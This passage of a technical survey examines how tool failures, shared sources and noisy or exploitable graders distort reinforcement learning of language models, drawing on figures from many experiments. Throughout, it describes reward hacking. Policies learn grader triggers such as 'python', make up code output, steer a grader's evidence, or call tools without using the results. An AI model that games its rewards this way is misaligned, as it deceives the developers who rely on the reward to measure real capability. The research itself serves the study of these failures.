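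Language models that compare answers tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones, though less consistently. Gupta and Joshi cite results on 500 MATH problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. Access to an interpreter should reduce both kinds of error where they come from bad arithmetic, but the published accuracy figures for CoSineVerifier do not separate the remaining errors by kind. Timeouts and crashes tend to cause false negatives because developers usually score them as zero.

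## When the model and its grader depend on the same tools

Policies also search, calculate and run code, and their tools fail in the same ways as a grader's. If only the policy's tool fails, the grader can still score the answer correctly, but the update may encourage or discourage the wrong behavior. If the policy and the grader use the same source, or the policy can affect what the grader finds, the reward itself becomes less reliable.

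### Blame for a failed call

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the same factual question, four by searching and four from memory. When the search engine works, all four that search are right, and so are three of the four that rely on memory. The group-relative advantage is +0.38 for each right answer and −2.65 for the wrong one, so the average advantage is +0.38 for searching and −0.38 for relying on memory.

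Now suppose the search engine times out in two of the searches, and those two rollouts give wrong answers. A right answer now has an advantage of +0.77 and a wrong one −1.29, so the average advantage is −0.26 for rollouts that search and +0.26 for those that rely on memory. Every reward is accurate, but the two timeouts have reversed the group's effect on the policy, which is now pushed away from searching. Other prompts will outweigh this one if timeouts are rare, but if they are common, the policy will learn to search less. That is a mistake only if the search engine works better after training than during it.

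A failed call can also do harm after the tool recovers, because the error message stays in the policy's context. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They resumed unfinished attempts after inserting either one to three failed actions with their error messages or neutral text of the same length. The failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text. These were invalid actions rather than outages, but an outage leaves similar text in the context.

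Some rewards directly penalize the policy for a tool's result. *QREF* (2026) trains a model to rewrite search queries. Software runs the rewritten queries and checks whether the results contain the entities that the question requires. It also imposes a large penalty for empty or malformed results, so that the policy cannot benefit from degenerate queries. But a search engine that is briefly down also returns nothing, so a penalty based only on the result would penalize the policy for the outage.

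### Varying the search tool during training

A reward for the final answer can also credit a search that found nothing useful. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, examined a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many projects use to train search agents. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on documents missing from this copy. With the Search-R1 method, the rollouts were all wrong for 1,624 of these questions and all right for 831, so those questions had no effect on the update. The other 866 had mixed results. Their right answers may have come largely from memory, but the update also reinforced the searches that preceded them.

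When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained, the scores of four training methods rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the methods. When they removed the 3,321 questions, training on the old and the repaired collection gave scores within about a point of each other. The missing documents therefore caused the gap. The experiment cannot show how much of it came from the 866 misleading groups, because the incomplete collection also made thousands of other questions useless for practice.

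In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four different search engines. One returned random passages, and another, BM25, matched keywords. The other two used E5, which compares the meanings of texts, one with exact search and the other with a faster approximation.

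| Engine in training and testing | Searches as training went on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Soon stopped | 24.1% |
| BM25 | Increased | 35.2% |
| E5, approximate | Moderate | 37.9% |
| E5, exact | Moderate | 43.0% |

The policy stopped using a tool that never helped and made more calls to one that sometimes did. The scores don't measure how much lasting harm a weak engine did, because each model also used its training engine in the test. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues swapped the engines after training. The model trained with BM25 scored 24.3 per cent on SimpleQA questions with BM25 and 54.0 per cent with Google. The model trained with exact E5 scored 60.3 per cent with Google. For these questions, the engine in the test mattered far more than the engine in training. But this experiment left out the model trained on random passages, which is the most likely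 to have suffered lasting harm, because a policy that no longer searches would gain nothing from a better engine.

*Search-R1* (2025) varied the number of passages returned per search. With five passages, the training reward rose fastest in the first 200 steps, then declined and became unstable. The reward ended highest with three passages. *Search-R1* proposes that irrelevant passages teach the policy to disregard search results, but the reward curves alone cannot confirm this.

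### One false page, two readers

In all these experiments, the grader had a stored reference answer. A grader that searches for itself may find the same pages as the policy. Take the town with a new mayor again:

1. The policy searches, finds a year-old article and names the predecessor.
2. The grader searches, finds the same article and gives the answer a reward of 1.

The policy takes a wrong answer from the article, and the grader marks it correct because it relies on the same article. Suppose six of eight rollouts use the article, while two open the town's website and name the new mayor. The six wrong rollouts get an advantage of +0.58 and the two right ones get −1.73, so the update discourages the policy from checking a second source. If the grader used a correct stored answer instead, the signs would be reversed.

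The grader's agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct, because the grader would have agreed whether or not the article was true. Suppose 10 per cent of pages are wrong, the policy and the grader both rely on whatever page they find, and all the wrong pages name the same person. The policy is then right 90 per cent of the time before any grading.

| Pages that the policy and grader read | Answer is right if the grader agrees | False-positive rate | J |
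|---|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 98.8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| The same page half the time | 94.0% | 55% | 0.4 |
| Always the same page | 90.0% | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, agreement leaves the probability at 90 per cent, where it started, and J shows that none of the true reward signal remains. Yet the grader's verdict is correct 90 per cent of the time in every row, so a developer who measured only its accuracy could not tell a useful grader from one that approves everything.

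Experiments support each half of this argument separately. Themis followed a falsified weather report when it graded answers, and the research agents in *DRNOISE* often adopted the conclusions of planted pages. Neither experiment involved training a policy against a grader that read the same false page, so they cannot show how large the effect would be. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose more generally that policies and graders that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

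Grading against a stored reference answer removes the shared dependence only if that answer came from a source other than the shared tool. The answer key for Themis's weather questions doesn't meet this condition, because it came from the weather tool.

### Steering the grader's evidence

A policy can also affect what its grader finds, most simply through the wording of its claims. VeriScore uses the claim as the search query, so a claim that a named person is mayor will tend to bring up pages that connect that person with the office, including old ones. A search for "current mayor", without a name, might find the successor. Graders can accept such matches very readily, as most of the judges in *Judges Follow the Reference* did.

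The policy has more direct control over the evidence when the grader reads only the pages that an answer cites. It can then earn a reward by citing a page that agrees with the answer and leaving out one that doesn't. A policy with several search tools can similarly benefit from choosing the source that the grader uses. If the grader checks answers against an old encyclopedia, an answer from that encyclopedia is more likely to be rewarded than one from today's news.

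A policy can learn to steer the grader's search without planning to. Some rollouts will happen to use a phrase or a source that leads the grader to confirming evidence, and the update makes these choices more common. If they lead the grader to accept wrong answers often enough, the grader has an exploitable error. So far this is only inferred from how the graders work, because the experiments with VeriScore and similar methods did not measure whether policies learned to steer the search.

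### Tool calls that make no difference

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse problem, in which the policy calls a tool but does not use the result. They define tool-call hacking as earning high rewards for correct formatting and answers with reasoning that does not causally depend on the tools' results. One sign is that the policy makes the same kind of call whatever the question. Another is that its reasoning and answer stay the same when a tool's result changes meaningfully.

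Their remedy gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each search, the policy must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, which items it relies on. The reward for a correctly formatted rollout is:

R = (R_cite + R_change + R_answer) / 3

R_cite is the average score of the citation statements, with +1 for each valid statement and −1 for each invalid one. R_change measures whether the policy responds to its evidence. If the policy called a result helpful, the software replaces the cited text with irrelevant text and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.6. If the policy called the result unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant but possibly false passage written by a language model, and the reward is larger the more the probability rises.

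R_answer mixes two scores. One measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and the other compares the answer with the reference. The first has more weight early in training, and the weight shifts to the second as the policy gets more answers right.

This reward can be higher for a wrong answer with a citation than for a correct answer without one. Suppose the two answer scores have equal weight, and a rollout cites the old article and names the former mayor. It can score 1 for its citation, 0.6 for responding to the change, 1 for support and 0 for correctness, for a total of 0.70. A rollout that names the new mayor from memory, without citations, scores 0.17. The evidence the policy cites therefore determines part of the policy's reward, although Ma and colleagues did not test whether the policy exploited this.

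The Proof-of-Use paper compares its method with DeepResearcher, which rewards only format and final answers. Given the same set of tools, the DeepResearcher policy made 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 per cent to the tool for opening pages. The Proof-of-Use policy spread its calls more evenly and scored higher on all seven question sets. On HotpotQA, a language model accepted 67.2 per cent of its answers, compared with 61.7 per cent for DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the Proof-of-Use policy's score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original two-tool DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

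A preference for one tool does not prove that the policy ignores that tool's results. A more direct test replaced a tool's result with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use policy marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent, but they give only one example and do not report how often it occurred. Their policy also started from demonstrations by GPT-5, so the new rewards may not account for its whole advantage. The demonstrations alone did not produce the full advantage, since a model trained only on them reached 45.5 per cent on HotpotQA.

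Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how often search agents use what they retrieve. They had a language model judge whether each piece of reasoning properly used the search result before it. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 scored 56.4 per cent and the best agent tested scored 58.6 per cent. On another set of questions, a version of Search-R1 trained with an added reward for format scored 24.1 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for the ordinary version, although both answered about 48 per cent of the questions correctly.

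Despite that drop, the model may still have relied on the pages and only stopped writing out its reasoning. With the format reward, the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning only 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for the ordinary version.

Zhou and colleagues added rewards for consistency between the search results, the reasoning and the answer, and proper use of the results rose by about 14 per cent. These rewards check agreement with the retrieved text but not whether that text is true. Training a policy to follow its search results more closely therefore helps it benefit from accurate pages but also makes it easier to mislead with false ones.

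### Paying for useful calls

A developer can also reward tool use more directly. Jin and colleagues added a small bonus when the policy gave a wrong answer but its search had found a passage containing the right one. The bonus lowered the average score in three of four comparisons, by up to 4.9 points, and raised it by 0.3 in the other. Jin and colleagues suggest that the policy already learns to search well from the final-answer reward. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that, in three of five settings, rewarding only the final answer worked better than all the methods they compared that also assigned credit to single steps.

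Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, studied models that answer questions about images. These models write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture, but the crop often misses the object in question, and the model answers correctly anyway. The FaithEyes reward includes a term for the share of calls that worked and helped:

r_tool = 1 − (n_fail + n_unhelpful) / n_tool

Here n_tool is the number of calls, n_fail counts calls that crashed or returned nothing, and n_unhelpful counts crops that did not show the subject of the question. With four calls, one crash and one useless crop, r_tool is 0.5. Its weight in the total reward is 0.2, so it adds 0.1. Because r_tool is a share of the calls, making more calls does not by itself raise it.

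Wang and colleagues also trained a version that gave this bonus only for correct answers. The share of failed calls twice rose sharply, peaking at about 18 per cent, and the number of calls then fell towards zero and never recovered. When the bonus did not depend on correctness, failures stayed low. The researchers suggest that when the model cannot answer a question, the restricted version gives it no bonus however well it uses the tool, so nothing discourages broken code. This explanation is plausible but untested.

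OpenReward also gave its bonus only when the verdict was correct, and there the restriction helped by preventing excessive searching. The two results need not conflict, because OpenReward trained a grader to choose a suitable search tool, whereas FaithEyes needed working code from a model that could often answer without it.

The independent bonus made tool use much more relevant. The two main parts of FaithEyes are the reward for helpful calls and feedback, during the model's reasoning, on whether each crop was useful. On the hardest of three image tests, Wang and colleagues looked only at correct answers for which the model had produced a crop. The share of these answers with a useful crop rose from 4.6 per cent without the two parts to 53.1 per cent with both.

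The same model makes the crops and judges them, so it could miss its own mistakes. Using a much larger model as the judge in training barely changed accuracy and raised measured usefulness from 53.1 to 56.2 per cent. This suggests that self-judging did little harm. However, the larger model was also used to measure usefulness in the final test, so the test would not have revealed that model's own mistakes.

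### A separate signal for calls that run

To reduce failed calls, *The Cost of Failure* proposes Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping. For each rollout, the software computes R_tool, the share of tool calls that executed, or 0 if there were none. It normalises this share within the group, exactly as it does the reward for success, and mixes the two advantages:

A = (1 − λ) · A_success + λ · A_tool

When λ is 0, only success counts. The software normalises the two rewards separately before adding them, which keeps their scales comparable and provides a signal even when all rollouts succeed or all fail. If it added them first, the influence of each would depend on how much it varied within the group.

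Wang and colleagues compared this method with training on success alone and training with a plain reward for valid calls. The tasks were mathematics with code (ReTool), questions about charts (OpenThinkImg) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The table shows overall accuracy.

| Task and model size | Success only | Plain reward for valid calls | Separate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% |
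| ReTool, 8B | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 44.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 49.2% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% |

Compared with training on success alone, the new method also reduced the share of the context taken up by failed calls and error messages by 26.5 to 67.7 per cent. The plain reward increased that share in three of the six settings, even though it used the same information. The new method improved accuracy most where it reduced this share most. This is consistent with old errors distracting the model, but six settings are too few to establish that.

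A call counts as valid if it runs, so a policy would get full credit for a calculation that returned a wrong number or a search that returned an outdated article. The method can therefore discourage failed calls but cannot detect inaccurate results. A policy could also raise its score by making trivial calls that always run, since a rollout with no calls gets 0.

The separate advantage can make an outage more harmful. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, but one has a call that timed out. Training on success alone would give every rollout an advantage of zero. A_tool is −2.65 for the rollout with the timeout and +0.38 for the rest, however small the difference in their shares of valid calls. With λ at 0.5, the timeout gives a correct rollout an advantage of −1.32, so the update pushes its probability down.

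### Leaving tool output out of the loss

A rollout with tool calls contains text from two sources, namely the policy and its tools. Training software commonly excludes the tools' text from the loss with a mask. Without GRPO's limits on the size of an update, the masked loss for one rollout is:

L = −(1 / Σₜ mₜ) · Σₜ mₜ · A · log π(yₜ | earlier text)

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to token yₜ, and A is the rollout's advantage. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that the policy wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool.

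The policy did not write the search results, so the advantage doesn't indicate whether it should produce that text. Without the mask, a successful rollout would make the policy more likely to produce such passages itself, which could teach it to invent search results, and a failed rollout would make accurate passages less likely. Retrieved pages can also be much longer than the policy's own text and would dominate the average. FaithEyes excludes tool results for similar reasons, in both reinforcement learning and the supervised training before it, so that the model learns to write code and answers instead of predicting what its tools will return.

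The mask does not change A, which still comes from the reward. The tool's text also stays in the context and influences every later token. In the mayor example with a shared source, the mask covers the old article, but the policy wrote the query that found the article and the sentence that names the former mayor, so both still receive an advantage of +0.58.

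## What wrong rewards do to training

One wrong reward rarely changes a policy much, because each update averages over many rollouts. The damage depends on whether the errors cancel out over many updates or keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. It is systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the prompt or response, such as topic or format. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. Most of the experiments below start with an accurate grader and deliberately add errors, so that researchers can compare the reward with the correct grade throughout training.

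### Random errors shrink the signal

Let u be the false-positive rate and v the false-negative rate. Let r* be the reward that a response deserves, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong response earns 1 with probability u, so its average reward is u. A right response earns 1 − v on average. One formula covers both cases:

E[r | r*] = u + (1 − u − v) · r* = u + J · r*

If a share m* of the group is right, the group's expected average is u + J · m*. Group-relative training subtracts the average, and u disappears:

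E[r − m] = J · (r* − m*)

The remaining signal is the true signal multiplied by J. For the two graders that Gupta and Joshi compare on 500 MATH problems (MATH-500), J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the rule-based checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the language-model grader. In a group where half the rollouts are correct, a correct rollout would score 0.5 above the group average if graded without errors. The expected margin is 0.448 with the rule-based checker and 0.251 with the language-model grader.

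Errors also change the standard deviation of the rewards, so dividing by it scales the advantages by a further factor. When half the answers in a group are right, the standard deviation stays close to 0.5 with either grader, so the advantages shrink by about the same proportion as the rewards.

### One wrong reward among eight

The formula describes an average over many groups, but in a single group, one error changes every advantage. The table starts from the coat problem, with four right and four wrong rollouts, and adds one error of each kind.

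| Rollouts | No error | One right answer scored 0 | One wrong answer scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, scored correctly | +1 (four) | +1.29 (three) | +0.77 (four) |
| Scored wrongly | none | −0.77 (one) | +0.77 (one) |
| Wrong, scored correctly | −1 (four) | −0.77 (four) | −1.29 (three) |

In the middle column, the mean reward falls to 3/8 and the standard deviation to 0.48. The misgraded rollout is pushed down as much as the wrong ones, and the other right rollouts are pushed up more than they would be under correct grading. The total advantage of the four right answers falls from 4 to 3.1. It falls by the same amount if the grader accepts one wrong answer instead.

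### Errors that hit the whole group

Errors can cancel out within a group only if they affect each rollout independently, and a tool often fails for all of them at once. If a crash gives every rollout a score of 0, the prompt just provides no training signal, but an outdated page can reverse the sign of every advantage.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out the average effect of reversals. If all the rewards in a group flip together with probability p, the average advantage is

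(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

where A is the advantage without errors. Both error rates equal p here, so 1 − 2p is J again. With p at 0.1, nine groups in ten push in the right direction and one pushes the opposite way, which leaves 80 per cent of the signal on average.

The same error rates can also come from two independent faults, one that rejects all the right answers in a group and one that accepts all the wrong ones. If each occurs in 10 per cent of groups, 81 per cent of groups keep their advantages, 1 per cent have them reversed, and 18 per cent give no signal because every reward is the same. The average advantage is still 80 per cent of its error-free value, but far fewer updates go in the wrong direction.

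To find out how strongly errors cluster in practice, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen model answer 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each. The correlation between a checker's errors within a group was 0.53, where 0 would mean that they are independent and 1 that they always occur together. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of independent verdicts:

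8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

Eight rollouts therefore give about as much information about the checker's errors as two independent ones would. The clustering varied with the form of the answer, from near zero for answers with units or percent signs to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. In partial data from a larger model, overall clustering was 0.66.

Some of this correlation may not come from a shared fault. If a checker errs on 40 per cent of the answers to some prompts and 2 per cent of the answers to others, its errors will cluster by prompt even if they occur independently across rollouts. Xin did not separate the two explanations and ran no training. The study's finding that about two thirds of the groups had eight identical rewards is similarly ambiguous, because easy and hard prompts would produce many such groups even with a perfect checker.

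Clustering alone doesn't change the average signal, but it makes individual groups less reliable. Over a long run, the clustered errors still cancel out if they vary each time a prompt is used, but not if the prompt produces the same error every time, as it would with a page saved before training.

### Direction and speed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned J into a theory of how training unfolds. In its simplest version, p is the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, and it changes over time as

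dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. J is the only term that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests and flipped the verdict on each rollout separately, at chosen rates. They ran every setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the test problems on the first attempt.

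| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The boundary at zero is as sharp as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy for every positive J, but takes longer when J is lower. At J = 0.5, for instance, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs about twice as many steps. The experiment cannot confirm that the final accuracy is the same, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. The prediction fails when developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, as many do. The policy then settles at a balance point that depends on J, and more training does not close the gap in accuracy.

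The two rows with J at 0.3 have different scores, and the run with false positives scored lower. Rad and colleagues cite their predicted speeds for late training in support, but those speeds imply the opposite: errors should die out faster when there are no false negatives. The start of training explains the difference better. The untrained model solved about one problem in eight, so a group of eight rollouts might have one right and seven wrong. With a false-negative rate of 70 per cent, the right rollout is rewarded 30 per cent of the time and then has an advantage of +2.65, so its average advantage is +0.79. With a false-positive rate of 70 per cent, the right rollout is always rewarded, but so are about five of the wrong ones, and its average advantage is only +0.59. This account is rough because real prompts vary in difficulty.

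By symmetry, the result reverses when seven in eight rollouts are correct. False positives should therefore do more harm than false negatives while a policy is weak, and less once it is strong.

### How much random flipping training can absorb

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and they drew new errors each time a problem came up. When they flipped whole groups, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the error-free result (89.0 per cent) at every tested flip rate up to 20 per cent, and fell by 2 points at 30 per cent. The best scores fell from 90.0 per cent without errors to 81.7 per cent at a flip rate of 40 per cent and 59.9 per cent at a flip rate of 50 per cent.

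The margins of error are wide. At 20 per cent, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50 per cent, J is zero, but the policy still improved on its starting score of 48.7 per cent. One reason may be that the software never flipped the penalty for leaving out a code block, so the policy could still learn the format.

They also compared four ways to spread errors at a rate of 10 per cent. The table gives the best validation scores.

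| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results in the group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test, for every rollout | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests of one rollout | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| One test of one rollout | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors in single rollouts. These errors were drawn afresh each time, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Xin's result. When all the rewards in a group have a 10 per cent chance of flipping together, 90 per cent of groups contain no error. When each of the 16 rollouts has the same chance of flipping separately, only 19 per cent of groups (0.9¹⁶) contain no error, and the errors scramble the ranking in the rest. Many of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

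The pattern was less regular when a language model judge replaced the tests and predicted their results. The policy reached 87.1 per cent with a judge of 30 billion parameters, but with one of 4 billion it peaked at 70.4 per cent and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted many more wrong ones. Because each judge was used in only one run, it is unclear whether the policy had found a particular weakness in the judge.

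Lv and colleagues (2025) report even greater tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 per cent without flips. With 50 per cent flipped, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

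The effect of wrong rewards depends on the policy as well as the grader. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models can learn from noisy rewards when they are already well suited to the task, but learn poorly from them otherwise. A model whose score rises by 67 points when trained on such a noisy signal probably had much of the skill already and mainly had to learn to use it.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

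*Spurious Rewards* (2025) made the boldest claim of robustness to wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were all supposed to be wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 ended within 5 per cent of that of a model trained on correct labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels and found that eight were right.

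The labels were answers from the model that a checker had rejected. Some of these supposedly wrong answers were right, because some answer keys listed only one of several valid answers and the checker also missed equivalent forms. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, then used algebra software and a language model to compare them with the labels. They removed 16.4 per cent of the data. A final check of 100 examples by hand found no more mistakes.

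The same model, retrained on the 12,769 remaining problems, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The average drop in score across the benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

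These labels did harm because they were easy for the model to match. During training it earned 149 per cent more reward from the wrong labels than from the correct ones, and its answers became less varied. Its score with several attempts at each problem fell by up to 6.1 points from its level before training. Training had reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make and made other answers less likely.

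A right answer to a mislabelled prompt always earns 0, so v is 1 and J equals −u, where u is the share of wrong answers that match the label. The theory predicts collapse, but the model's score on first attempts ended slightly above its starting point. With random numbers as labels, u is close to zero and the policy should only drift, but it scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The theory may get these two cases the wrong way round because it treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real model an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others.

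A second experiment used errors that people had made. In BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, the grader runs the policy's query and the reference query and compares the results. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 sampled examples by hand, then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. A faulty reference query has the same effect as a wrong answer key, even if the database runs it correctly.

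They also call the random flips in Lv and colleagues' experiment unrealistic, because a rule-based checker's errors are not random.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that depend on the response. They trained two models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which software can always compute the right answer. Before training, the models got about a fifth of the sums right. The table shows how often a single answer was right after 500 training steps.

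| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
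| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The milder outcomes in the upper rows are called delays. The policy learned more slowly but got close to the clean result, although OLMo trained with random false negatives was still 13.5 points behind when training ended. When the grader rejected one format, the policy switched to another. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector.

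The tolerance and the word "Certainly" caused a plateau, in which the policy improves but stops improving too soon. With the tolerance, almost every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the reward no longer pushed the policy from nearly right answers to right ones. The grader's error rate before training did not predict the result well. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the policies ended up worse. The one-sided reward may have taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

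The word "Python" caused a collapse. The policy wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to a correct solution. For the sum above, it gave an output of −33.0534, when the answer is 79.637.

To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain it. If a word occurs in three right rollouts and one wrong one in the coat example, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

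| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A trigger phrase that tends to appear in good answers leads to a plateau, because the policy can keep solving the problem while repeating the phrase. A trigger that tends to appear in bad answers is dangerous if it is common. The common trigger "Reason step by" led the policy to repeat its instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was about as closely tied to wrong answers but rarer, and the policy stopped using it before it could become common.

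An exploit also has to be reliable to make training collapse. When "python" fooled the grader only 80 per cent of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the policy ignored the trigger. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same three outcomes, so model size offered no protection.

However, the effect of these errors depended on how the policy behaved at the start of training. A small model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the error involving that word had no effect. The model was more vulnerable to numerical tolerances, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. Its training collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, one part in 10,000, which many real checkers use. At that tolerance, training stayed on a plateau.

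Real graders have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted empty phrases typical of the start of a solution. After the policy was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". The fine-tuned checker in the experiments by Huang and colleagues likewise accepted a single "{".

The theoretical groundwork came from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017), which models an agent whose observed rewards differ from the true ones in some states. The paper identifies conditions under which the agent can still find the best behaviour, but it also shows, in Gupta and Joshi's summary, that a few corrupted states can be enough to make the agent lose nearly all the true reward it could have obtained. This happens because the agent seeks high rewards. If one state in a thousand gives too high a reward,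 an agent that finds it will keep going back, so it will encounter errors far more often than one time in a thousand.

### How often a trusted check has to step in

Egashira and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did so on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, this only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse required a perfect grader on every second step.

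In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted every answer, so its rewards no longer distinguished between rollouts, and all of the useful signal came from the perfect grader. A developer who uses this remedy therefore has to run both graders, though the policy may learn from only one.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

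At an error rate of 10 per cent, whole-group flips lowered scores by 0.6 points in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, and wrong labels lowered them by 1.5 points in Zhu and Kang's. These raw losses look less different than the papers' titles, which call an imperfect verifier "good enough" in the first case and noisy data "destructive" in the second.

But the two policies had very different amounts to gain. Clean training raised Qwen3 8B by about 40 points, so its loss was 1.5 per cent of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already strong, and its loss was 15 per cent of the 9.8-point gap between training on correct labels and training on wrong ones. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disparity. The rest is consistent with the type of error, since fresh random flips tend to offset each other over time, while a wrong label pushes the policy in the same direction every time the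 problem comes up.

The results also conflict on which errors do more harm. False positives did more harm in the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, but random false negatives did more harm to OLMo in the arithmetic experiment. The policies' success rates might explain the difference. The Python policy never solved more than about a fifth of its problems, while OLMo got most of its sums right, and by the earlier calculation false negatives should do more harm when a policy is usually right. But Qwen3-1.7B also got most sums right, and false positives hurt it slightly more.

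Unreliable tests can also do less harm than their error rate suggests. In one study, gaps in the unit tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems, apparently because the policy never learned to exploit the gaps.

### Where errors in tools fit

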